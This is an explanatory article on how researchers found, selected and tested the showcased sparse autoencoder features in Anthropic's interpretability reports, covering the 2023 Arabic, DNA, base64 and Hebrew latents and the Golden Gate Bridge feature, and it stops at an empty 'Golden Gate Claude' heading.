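# How the showcased features in sparse autoencoder reports were found and chosen

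## Why reports show only a few features out of millions

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. These parts, called features, number in the thousands or millions, but reports display only a few dozen. Some of those became well known outside the field, especially one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. How much these examples reveal about the rest depends on how researchers found them and why they chose them.

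A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, the activation vector. Interpreting that list one neuron at a time mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a particular mixture of many neurons, and the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm because only a few concepts matter at any one token.

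A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding those directions. The full set it learns is called a dictionary, and each unit of the dictionary is a latent. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls a latent a "feature" in its reports, and people have kept using that word for the named examples.

### From an activation vector to a weighted sum

The network has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector and computes one number per latent, the latent's activation, with every negative result set to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its activation and adds everything up, aiming to get the original vector back. In the notation of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's report on its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, slightly simplified:

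$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ the reconstruction, $F$ the number of latents, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ the activation of latent $i$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ its direction, and $\mathbf{b}$ a constant offset. Training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity small, on average over a great many tokens:

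$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The squared difference penalises bad copies. The sum behind $\lambda$ is the sparsity penalty, which puts a price on every bit of activation. (This form assumes directions of length one. Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary and multiply each activation by the length, so that the network can't dodge the penalty with tiny activations and very long directions.)

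The two conflict in a toy example with the vector (3, 4.1, 2), a dictionary of four latents and an offset of zero.

| Latent | Direction | Encoder's result | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| C | (1, 0, 0) | −1.1 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | −1.9 | 0 |

Five times A plus two times B gives (3, 4, 2), which misses the middle number by 0.1. Latents B, C and D could rebuild the vector exactly, with activations 2, 3 and 4.1. But with $\lambda$ at 0.1, the exact reconstruction has a loss of 0.91, while the inexact one has a loss of 0.01 + 0.7 = 0.71. Training therefore favours the slightly inaccurate reconstruction, which uses fewer latents.

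Sparse autoencoders trained on full-size models also give up some accuracy to keep few latents active. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

### How a latent gets a meaning

Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't specify what its latents should mean. Each latent is a direction identified only by a number, so someone has to work out what it responds to.

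The quickest way to see what a latent responds to is to run a large body of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the latent most strongly, called its top examples. Templeton and colleagues mostly illustrate a feature with a few passages from its top 20. But Bricken and colleagues point out that many neurons with several unrelated meanings seem to have only one when a reader sees just their top examples. For their scoring, they therefore divided the range between zero and a latent's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from all of them.

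Intervals of equal width don't necessarily contain equal numbers of activations, though. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 forum post, argues that showing the same number of texts per interval hides how few activations are strong, and that naming a latent after its top examples gives "a false sense of security". The post proposes printing each interval's share of all activations next to its texts, which seems an easy fix. Bricken and colleagues had already given the main reason to focus on strong activations, which is that they affect the model's output more. Their argument is good for their own one-layer model, where a latent's effect is close to proportional to its activation, but they concede that it is not conclusive for larger models. How much weak activations matter also depends on the use. They matter little to somebody who wants to push a latent to an extreme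 value, but an alarm that sounds whenever a latent is active at all would give a false positive for every irrelevant weak activation.

A language model usually writes the labels, because there are millions of latents, too many to describe by hand. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method, which is to collect the texts on which a latent is active and ask a language model what they have in common. Its map of 16,384 latents from Gemma Scope, Google's open collection of dictionaries, also uses a language model to name the clusters. Labels made this way are guesses, so Bricken and colleagues tested theirs by giving Claude only the label and asking it to predict the latent's activation on text it had not seen. They collected 540 predictions per latent and correlated them with the true values.

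All of this concerns what a latent responds to, but a latent could respond to something perfectly consistently and still have no effect on what the model does next. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means fixing the latent at a chosen value while the model runs and observing how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues split the activation vector into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remainder it had missed, changed one latent in the reconstruction, added the remainder back unchanged and let the model continue. They expressed the chosen value as a multiple of the latent's maximum activation, and interesting results typically required values the latent never reaches by itself. They mostly worked between −10 and 10 times the maximum, because at around 100 times the model tends to break down and, for instance, repeat one token forever.

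### Specificity and sensitivity

A label can be wrong in two ways. Suppose a latent has the label "volcanoes", and somebody checks a million tokens by hand (the numbers are invented):

| | Text concerns volcanoes | Text concerns something else |
|---|---|---|
| Latent active | 400 | 100 |
| Latent silent | 600 | 998,900 |

In interpretability reports, specificity is how often the concept is present when the latent is active, here 400 out of 500, or 80%. Statisticians call this precision. Sensitivity is how often the latent is active when the concept is present, here 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. In medicine, "specificity" would mean the share of non-volcano tokens on which the latent is inactive. That share is 99.99% here, but almost any rarely active latent could match it.

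Top examples, intervals and labels are all based on the upper row of the table. The 600 misses never appear in a display of activating text, even one sampled honestly. Templeton and colleagues measured specificity for their opening examples by having Claude 3 Opus grade roughly 1,000 activations of each. They wrote that they found sensitivity harder to quantify.

Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), members of the same team tested whether four features showcased in the main report were active where their concepts appeared. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for relevance to each concept. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to assess. The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions were inactive on most snippets where their concept was present. One passage about nerve fibres failing to grow through scar tissue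 scored 10 out of 10 for neuroscience, yet the brain sciences feature was inactive on every token of it. Other latents were active on some of the missed snippets, including one that tends to be active near the word "brain". The misses are clear, though Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like remarks at a lab meeting.

A later experiment suggests that the fault lies at least partly in the latents themselves. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents without using labels. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many of those activated the latent. On a dictionary for Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, most latents did well. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23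 on a fifth or fewer. Bad imitations don't explain the failures, because human judges found 79% of the texts that failed to activate their latent indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages.

A latent usually responds to text that closely resembles its own examples, but the showcased Claude features missed most of the text that fitted their labels. The most likely explanation is that the labels were broader than the latents. The comparison is loose because the models differ and because Tian and colleagues had to drop nearly four-fifths of the latents they sampled, including the rare ones. They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider, so latents in very large dictionaries may be less sensitive.

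### Dictionaries too large to read

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a latent as dead if it never activated on a sample of ten million tokens.

| Dictionary | Latents | Dead | Left over (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

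The headline figure of 34 million therefore overstates the size of the largest dictionary almost threefold. Even so, reading the remaining 12 million latents at one minute each, day and night, would take a person more than twenty years. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that its dictionaries held too many features to inspect exhaustively, which made it necessary to develop methods of searching them.

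Even the 2023 dictionary, with 4,096 latents, was too big to examine carefully. Bricken and colleagues set aside 168 latents as dead and another 292 because they were active on fewer than one text in a million. The team's only manual work was done by a single annotator, who scored 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons.

Twelve million latents also don't cover everything the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Concepts that are rare in the training text tend not to have their own latent. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short" of a full set. This estimate appears in the limitations section of the 2024 web version, which has no abstract. In the abstract of the arXiv version, posted in May 2026, the team call their suite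 of features incomplete and write that they "lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

### Three choices between a dictionary and its reader

Researchers must choose which latents to show, which texts to print beside them and which experiments to report. Even if they make one of these choices carefully, another can still mislead readers.

Templeton and colleagues mainly searched for latents by giving the model a prompt on some topic and looking at which latents were most active, so their findings lean towards topics they thought to test. They chose their four opening examples for having straightforward interpretations, and warn that these do not represent the dictionary as a whole. Bricken and colleagues call their examples "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze", since a short program can recognise Arabic script or a DNA sequence,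 but not text about fantasy games. This selection is reasonable because both teams wanted to show that interpretable latents exist, and one good example is enough for that. Both teams also scored random samples, because selected examples are not evidence about the typical latent.

The choice of texts matters even when a latent is picked at random, because almost any latent looks more coherent in the texts that activate it most strongly. "Representative" passages from a top 20 have been selected twice, first by ranking and then by the authors. The passages for Claude 3 Sonnet came from two public text collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, and included none of the conversations between user and assistant that the model was built for. A latent that matters mainly in such conversations may therefore be illustrated by forum posts and film dialogue. The example images were picked by hand, mostly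 from Wikimedia Commons.

Experiments are the hardest of the three to check from outside. A steering result depends on the latent, the prompt and the strength, and Templeton and colleagues report that the strength needed varies from latent to latent. A reader who sees one default answer beside one steered answer can't tell how many other combinations failed. The team's comparison with a simpler method has the same problem, because it started with seven latents on which steering had already worked. For each latent, they used a handful of example texts to build another direction, which worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. They don't present this comparison as rigorous, and it could not have found a case where the simpler method works and the latent doesn't.

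## The Arabic, DNA, base64 and Hebrew features of 2023

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues examined four latents in detail, one each for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences such as CCTGGTACTG, and base64, which writes computer data with 64 ordinary characters. A simple character rule can recognise each of these categories, so they could check a latent against millions of tokens instead of a few passages. Choosing latents this way also limited which kinds could become examples.

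The model had a single layer with 512 neurons, and all four latents come from its main dictionary of 4,096. The team tried to show that each latent has high specificity and sensitivity for its category and affects the model's output appropriately. They also checked that it isn't just one of the model's neurons and that a similar latent exists in a second model.

"Towards Monosemanticity" doesn't describe how the four features were first found. It thanks colleagues at Anthropic for helping to explore the dictionary at a "Feature Party", but doesn't list what they found there. The base64 feature, at least, was no surprise, because the team had already found a base64 neuron in an earlier study of a different kind of model. A base64 latent also appeared in their dictionaries so reliably that they used its presence as a debugging check.

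### The scoring rule

For each category, the team wrote a rule that gives every token a score:

$$\text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(s \mid \text{category})}{P(s)}$$

Here $s$ is a short string that ends at the token. The numerator is the probability of that string in text of the category, and the denominator is its probability in all the training text. A positive score means the string is more likely in the category than in general. The team estimated the denominator by multiplying the frequencies of the string's tokens. Because a latent's activation can also depend on earlier tokens, they tried strings of different lengths and kept the highest score.

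The team used a logarithm because they expected a latent's activation to follow a log-probability. They expected this because activations in a one-layer model feed almost linearly into the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token.

The DNA rule treats a sequence as random letters, with a probability of 1/4 each for A, C, G and T. Suppose a string consists of the tokens AGT and GCC, and each makes up one in a million training tokens (an invented figure). Then:

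$$P(s \mid \text{DNA}) = \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^6 \approx 0.00024, \qquad P(s) = 10^{-12}, \qquad \text{score} \approx 19.3$$

Some tokens, such as CAT, also occur in ordinary text, so the DNA rule always evaluates at least two tokens together. The base64 rule works the same way, with a probability of 1/64 for each of its 64 characters and one in ten billion for any other.

Scripts are easier, because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, keeps Arabic and Hebrew characters in blocks of their own. For Arabic, the team turned the probability around with Bayes' rule:

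$$P(s \mid \text{Arabic}) = \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)\,P(s)}{P(\text{Arabic})} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{score}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

They set $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)$ to 1 if every character in the string is Arabic and to one in ten billion otherwise. Arabic makes up about 0.13% of the training tokens, so the score is roughly 6.6 for an all-Arabic string and −16.4 for any other. This makes the rule a yes-or-no test for whole characters. The rule is less clear-cut for fragments, since the model often reads one Arabic character as two tokens. For a token that is only part of a character, they estimated how often it occurs in Arabic text.

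### How closely the Arabic latent follows its rule

The rule classifies 81% of the tokens that activate the Arabic latent as Arabic, about 620 times the share of Arabic tokens in the training text. The percentage ranges from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Even 25% is almost 200 times what chance would give, but most of the weakest activations are on tokens the rule doesn't count as Arabic.

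*Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the report, gives three possible reasons. The rule may be wrong, since it doesn't count a space or line break in the middle of an Arabic text as Arabic. The model, which is very weak, may be uncertain which script the text is in. Or the dictionary may be too small, so that concepts without a latent of their own appear as weak activity in many other latents. If the rule is at fault, the figures understate how specific the latent is, but if the dictionary is too small, the latent's weak activations do mix in unrelated content. The team didn't determine which explanation was right, but they weighted each activation by its strength and found that most of the total came from Arabic text.

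For sensitivity, they gave no separate percentage. Instead they reported a correlation of 0.74 between the latent's activation and the rule's yes-or-no answer, over about 40 million tokens. That is enough to work out a minimum. Let $a$ be the activation and let $y$ be 1 on Arabic tokens and 0 elsewhere. Since both are zero on nearly all tokens, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives:

$$\rho^2 \approx \frac{E[ay]^2}{E[a^2]\,E[y]} \le \frac{P(a>0 \text{ and } y=1)}{P(y=1)} = \text{sensitivity}$$

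The square of 0.74 is 0.55, so the latent could be inactive on up to about 45% of the tokens that the rule counts as Arabic. Some of the misses are systematic. In a sample of random texts, the latent was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the".

### Why the other correlations differ

| Latent | Correlation with its rule | Main reasons for disagreement | Correlation with closest latent in second model |
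|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | Rule rejects sequences containing spaces or punctuation | 0.92 |
| Arabic | 0.74 | Other latents cover "al-" and the first parts of characters | 0.91 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | Another latent covers the first parts of characters; rule rejects shared punctuation | 0.92 |
| base64 | 0.38 | Rule also accepts hexadecimal strings; other latents share the work | 0.85 |

A low correlation can mean a poor latent or a poor rule, so the team had to read examples to tell which. For DNA, they looked at random texts on which the rule and the latent disagreed, and in all but two the latent was indicating DNA that the rule had missed. The space in "TGG AGT", for example, made the rule fail. The latent was also active on the mark that introduces the sequence in "5'-TCT", which isn't DNA but which the model can use to predict that DNA comes next.

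The base64 rule has the opposite fault because it also gives high scores to hexadecimal strings, which use only digits and the letters A to F and have a separate latent in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues believe this is the main reason for the correlation of 0.38. They are probably right, but they had built a similar rule for hexadecimal and could have checked by removing those strings and recomputing the correlation.

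### Studying one latent out of several

Several latents often respond to the same category, so choosing a category didn't settle which latent to study. Bricken and colleagues mostly took the latent that was most active in each context. Another Arabic latent was active in exactly the places where the showcased one missed "al-". When the model reads a character as two tokens, a third Arabic latent covers the first token and the showcased latent covers the second. Only DNA has a single latent to itself, and that latent can be inactive on the first few tokens of a sequence.

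Base64 has three latents in this dictionary. The showcased one responds more to letters and another responds more to digits. This split makes sense because the tokenizer merges two digits in a row into a single token, so after a token with one digit, the next token can't start with a digit. The remaining latent puzzled the team until they noticed that it responded strongly to the token ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces. Its top examples contained base64 that decodes to readable text, unlike those of the other two.

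In a dictionary of only 512 latents, by contrast, one latent seems to be active on all base64. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has many more than three for base64. The sensitivity of a showcased latent therefore depends partly on the size of its dictionary. The team treats this splitting as a way of seeing the same category at different resolutions. That is reasonable for base64, because the three latents together seem to cover what the single one did, but somebody who looked only at the most active of the three would miss some of the base64 in a text.

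The sparsity penalty can also create such gaps. A forum post, *Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, models two concepts of which one implies the other, as "elephant" implies "animal". Suppose their directions are perpendicular and each has length one. Reconstructing an elephant with a separate latent for each concept takes an activation of 1 from each, or 2 in total. A single elephant latent pointing midway between the two directions needs only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4, for the same result. Training therefore favours an animal latent that is inactive on elephants, an effect known as absorption. The prefix "al-" implies Arabic script in the same way, so absorption might explain why the main Arabic latent is inactive on that prefix, although Bricken and colleagues did not test for it.

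### Effects on the model's output

To test whether the model uses the latents, the team first multiplied each latent's direction by the model's output weights to estimate how much it raises the likelihood of each possible next token. For the Arabic latent, most tokens score near zero, while a small, separate group of Arabic characters and parts of characters scores far higher. The DNA latent's top tokens are all letter combinations such as AGT and GCC. The separation is less sharp for base64, since a token like "fr" can be part of a base64 string but is also an abbreviation for French.

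These are estimates, so the team also changed the model's activity directly. In an ablation test, they set the Arabic latent to zero throughout a passage. In the example they discuss, the model's predictions of every Arabic token got worse, while its prediction of the full stop improved. In another test, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, and fixed the latent at the highest value they had observed. The model produced Arabic text instead. Doing the same with the base64 latent produced base64. These values were within the latents' natural range, unlike many of those that Templeton and colleagues later used to steer Claude 3 Sonnet.

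The latents' effects on the model's output are good evidence because the autoencoder learned only from activation vectors and never had access to the output weights. Nothing in its training forced a latent that responds to Arabic to promote Arabic as well. The inputs a latent responds to are weaker evidence by themselves. As a control, the team randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained a dictionary on the result. Many of this dictionary's latents were active on just one token, which made them so easy to describe that the median score for automatically written labels was higher than for the real model.

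Later work has made this problem look more serious. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained dictionaries with versions in which either the latents' directions or their activation patterns were restricted to random values. The random versions matched the trained ones on interpretability. On artificial data with known features, sparse autoencoders captured 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. An easily readable latent is therefore not enough to show that training has found a real part of the model. The evidence for the four latents of 2023 goes beyond readability, but it covers only those four.

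None of the four latents is simply a copy of a neuron. When the team searched for neurons with Arabic among their top 20 examples, they found one, with a single Arabic text. The neuron closest to both the Arabic and Hebrew latents responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and its correlation with the Hebrew latent is just 0.1. Somebody studying this model neuron by neuron would probably have overlooked both scripts.

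The matches in the second model are much closer, between 0.85 and 0.92. But this model differed from the first only in its random starting weights, with the same design and training text, so Towards Monosemanticity calls the result the most minimal form of universality. The Arabic latent may be more general. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, lists one in Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 8B with the automatic label "various forms of the Arabic script". Labels alone can be unreliable, though. Neuronpedia shows two for a latent in GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model. One language model labeled it "Arabic characters", and another suggested mixed symbols and a possible encoding problem. Testing the latent against a character rule like the one from 2023 could show which label is more accurate.

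### What a character rule leaves out

Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its closest match in the second model was 0.72, and all four showcased latents scored higher. This may be partly because the chosen categories are easy to score. Unlike membership in most topics, whether a token belongs to Arabic script is almost a yes-or-no matter for both the model and the rule, so a latent can represent it cleanly.

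Character rules can recognise a script or an encoding, but not a subject. This rules out a large group of latents that each respond to a common word in a particular kind of text. In one of the bigger dictionaries, over a hundred latents respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. One for mathematical prose makes words such as "denominator" more likely, and a narrower one for machine learning does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". A rule for either latent would have to identify the subject as well as the word "the".

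These latents surprised the team, and it isn't clear whether they are real parts of the model. The model might represent "the" and "physics" separately, with the autoencoder merging them because one active latent is penalized less than two. Or the model might really combine them, because the combination allows sharper predictions. Separately raising the probability of words that follow "the" and of physics words is less precise than directly predicting the noun phrases that follow "the" in physics. Bricken and colleagues think that the model does combine them, at least to some extent. The detailed case studies are of latents for whole scripts, which don't help to decide this, so they leave out one of the most common and most disputed kinds of latent in the dictionary.

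Nanda (2023) chose examples differently in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, training a dictionary on another one-layer model and looking at the first eight latents that weren't extremely rare. Six seemed interpretable, including one for headlines, one for phrases like "and I", and one for whatever follows "de", "se" or "le". None of the examples Nanda describes is for a whole script or encoding. The comparison is only suggestive, because eight is a small sample and the model was trained on different text, a mix of web pages and Python code.

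Other researchers have also preferred categories that are easy to define. *Interpretable Analysis of Features Found in Open-source Sparse Autoencoder (partial replication)* applies most of the 2023 tests to latents for full stops and the programming words "for", "else" and "import". The author found them by writing three prompts and picking active latents that looked interesting. The "else" latent failed one test because the tokens it promotes don't usually follow "else" in Python. All four passed the sensitivity test, but the author judged this from top examples, which can't show where a latent should have been active but wasn't. Bricken and colleagues could find gaps like the one at "al-" because they also looked at Arabic text on which their latent was silent.

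## The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a latent in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to the bridge's name in several languages, to descriptions of the bridge and to photographs of it. A rule based on characters, like those used in 2023, could recognise the English name but not the names in other languages, the descriptions or the photographs, so the team needed other tests. They had a second language model grade the texts that activate the latent. They also used the latent to steer Claude, and this made the feature famous.

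### Five latents on the word "Bridge"

The team also used the bridge to illustrate how to search a dictionary. They entered "The Golden Gate Bridge" as a prompt, ranked the latents by their activation on the word "Bridge", and read the automatically written labels. These five were the most active:

| Rank | What the latent responds to |
|---|---|
| 1 | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| 2 | The word "bridge" in several languages |
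| 3 | Words in phrases that contain "Golden Gate" |
| 4 | The word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, such as "Königin-Luise-Brücke" |
| 5 | Names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square |

Templeton and colleagues don't say whether they first found the bridge latent this way, but the example shows that one prompt is enough to find it. All five descriptions fit the word "Bridge" in this prompt, and they overlap. The activation vector at that word is a sum that includes contributions from all five latents, so the bridge latent accounts for only part of what the model represents there.

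The team doesn't explain why the top-ranked latent became the showcase. Its rank can't be the whole reason, since the ranking only compares activations on one word of one prompt. It does have practical advantages over the other four. Its label names one object, so a grader can usually tell whether a text mentions it. The bridge is famous, and there are photographs of it, as well as Wikipedia articles about it in many languages. Steering with the latent also has an obvious effect, whereas a model that used the word "bridge" more often might not attract much attention.

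The Golden Gate Bridge feature is one of four opening examples that the team selected "to have straightforward interpretations". The four "are not intended to be a representative example of all features". Clear interpretations make automated grading more reliable, so the four features' good scores partly reflect that choice.

The size of the dictionary matters too. Another opening example, the tourist attractions latent, comes from the smallest dictionary and responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower, the Tower of Pisa and the Sistine Chapel. Someone who had searched only that dictionary might have showcased a feature for landmarks in general.

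### A photograph and a map of neighbours

The dictionaries were trained only on text, but Claude 3 Sonnet also accepts images, so the team could run a picture of the bridge through the model and rank the latents again. This didn't work well at first because some latents are strongly active on many pictures, regardless of what they show. The team therefore discarded every latent that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. The bridge latent then ranked first, followed by two latents for places in San Francisco and the city's phone numbers, and one for landmarks and nature trails.

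The latent's activation on a photograph is good evidence that it responds to more than the words "Golden Gate Bridge". The filter is crude, though, because it would also remove any relevant latent that was active on both pictures, and a different second picture might have produced a different list.

Researchers can also search by starting from a known latent and looking at its neighbours. Templeton and colleagues measured how close two latents are by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Near the bridge latent they found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and nearby Solano County were farther away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, including the Médoc wine region and the Isle of Skye, were farther still. Anthropic's public announcement of the research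 also listed neighbouring latents for the Golden State Warriors, California's governor Gavin Newsom, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in the city.

The map covers all three dictionaries, so it also shows how detail increases with dictionary size. One San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake latents in this area, while the smallest has no counterpart nearby.

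The autoencoder's training did not specify that Alcatraz and the bridge are related, so the closeness of their features supports both labels. But it is easy to read too much into the published maps, because a member of the team chose which regions to point out.

### Grading a thousand activations

The team drew the roughly 1,000 activations of each opening example from the text on which they had trained the dictionary. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than Sonnet, then scored how well the label fitted each one:

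| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the text that activates the latent |
| 2 | The label is only loosely related to that text, or fits the context near it |
| 1 | The label is related to the context, but only vaguely or not near that text |
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole context, compared with ordinary internet text |

The researchers also checked some of the scores by hand and plotted how common each score was at each activation strength. For the bridge latent, nearly all of the strongest activations are on references to the bridge. Some weaker ones are on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments, and the scores fall as activation weakens.

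*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the forum post that objected to naming latents after their top examples, draws a different conclusion from the same plot. Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, and the post points out that text at the median activation scores as "irrelevant" to the bridge on the team's own scale. Its author estimates by eye that the label fits fewer than 10% of the latent's activations, and compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes what water does only in extreme cases.

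The two readings are compatible. Templeton and colleagues claim that the bridge is present when the latent is strongly active, and the post's point is that the latent usually isn't. The dispute is about whether the weak activations matter.

One is the argument from 2023 that strong activations affect the model's output more, which the team repeated in 2024. For single activations this is plausible, but there are many more weak ones. Suppose that 90% of activations are at a tenth of the maximum and the other 10% average 0.7 of the maximum (invented figures). The totals are then:

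$$0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.07$$

In this case the weak activations would make up 56% of the latent's total activity. A commenter on the post suggested measuring this by dividing the summed activation on bridge texts by the total. Bricken and colleagues had made a similar calculation for Arabic in 2023, but the 2024 report gives no such figure for the bridge. The commenter also noted that removing small activations harms a model's predictions, though less than removing large ones. So this reply is right that large activations matter more, but it doesn't justify ignoring the weak ones.

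Another reply is that the weakest activations are noise. The team had some evidence for this, since rounding small activations to zero improved specificity at the weak end and made the reconstructions only slightly worse. If the weakest activations are noise, the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" should apply to the latent together with a threshold. The post's author was sympathetic to this idea and suggested hiding activations below about half of the maximum. However, a threshold also hides any real mention of the bridge that activates the latent only weakly.

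The team also suggested that weak activations could be meaningful. An activation's strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the latent might respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ones, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The map of neighbours suggests how related examples could produce weak activations. Suppose the encoder measures activity along the bridge latent's direction, and the direction for Alcatraz has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with it (again an invented figure). An Alcatraz activation of 10 would then add 4 to the bridge latent's result, making the bridge latent weakly active unless the encoder's constant offset cancels this out.

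This would explain many low scores but not the lowest. A text about Alcatraz should get at least 1, since a vague connection is enough for that. If the post's reading of the plot is correct, about half of all activations are on texts where Claude 3 Opus found no connection at all. It may have missed some distant connections, but it seems more likely that much of the weak activity has nothing to do with the bridge. The name is accurate for strong activations, which is how the team uses it, but it may not describe everything that activates the latent.

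### Wikipedia's first sentence in six languages

The latent was active on every graded text, so the grades can't show how often it fails to activate on text about the bridge. As a basic check of this, Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. They removed any English in brackets so that the latent couldn't respond to the English name. The bridge latent had the highest average activation of all latents on each sentence.

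This is an impressive test of whether the latent works across languages, but it provides little evidence about sensitivity. The opening sentence of an encyclopedia article describes the bridge about as clearly as possible. A latent could pass this test and still be inactive on most brief mentions in novels, traffic reports or travel advice.

The team gave two reasons for not measuring sensitivity properly. It is hard to produce text about a concept without introducing a bias, and a latent may stand for something narrower than its label suggests. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* proposed searching a large text collection for the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the latent's activation on them. This test mostly avoids the first problem. It would miss descriptions that don't use the name, but finding that the latent rarely activates on the name would still be important,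 because the exact name is the easiest case. The test would also have helped with Anthropic's follow-up two months later, where the bridge was too rare in a general sample of text to assess. Researchers have since measured sensitivity for large sets of latents in other models, but those results don't establish how sensitive the bridge latent is.

### Steering at ten times the maximum

To steer with the bridge latent, the team fixed it at a multiple of its maximum on every token, in both the user's question and the model's answer. In the notation used earlier, with $m_i$ for the latent's maximum activation and $k$ for the chosen multiple, the new activation vector is:

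$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(k\,m_i - f_i(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

On a token unrelated to the bridge, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is usually zero, so the change adds $k$ times the latent's maximum in the latent's direction. If the latent is already at its maximum, the change adds only $k-1$ times that maximum. In both cases the latent ends up at $k$ times its maximum, and the rest of the model processes every token as if it were strongly about the bridge.

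With $k = 10$, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. In an example from Anthropic's announcement, the steered model answered a question about its physical form with "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", whereas Claude would normally reply that it is an AI model without one. In a milder example, the team set the transit infrastructure latent to 5 times its maximum, and the model mentioned a bridge when it otherwise wouldn't have.

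Templeton and colleagues consider this compelling evidence for their labels, and their argument is good. They based the labels only on texts that activate the latents, then intervened in conversations where the latents were inactive. If a label had been wrong, the intervention could easily have had an effect unrelated to that label.

However, the size of the intervention limits what it can prove. The authors suspect that steering usually needs values beyond the normal range because they change only one latent, while in normal text several related latents tend to be active together. The five latents on "Bridge" fit this explanation. If the model normally represents the bridge with a group of latents, one of them changed alone might have to be extremely active to make up for the others.

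A later paper, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), gives this some support. It reports that combining latents with similar representations improves steering, as expected if a single latent is only part of a concept. The improvement alone doesn't show that combining latents makes extreme values unnecessary.

An activation of 10 times the maximum never occurs in normal use, so steering at that level shows what the latent's direction can make the model do, rather than what the latent does when a user mentions the bridge. Bricken and colleagues had also set their Arabic latent to zero in Arabic text and found that the model's predictions got worse. The 2024 report doesn't include an equivalent test for the bridge, which would be to switch off the latent in a text about San Francisco and see whether the model gets worse at predicting words related to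 the bridge.

### Golden Gate Claude

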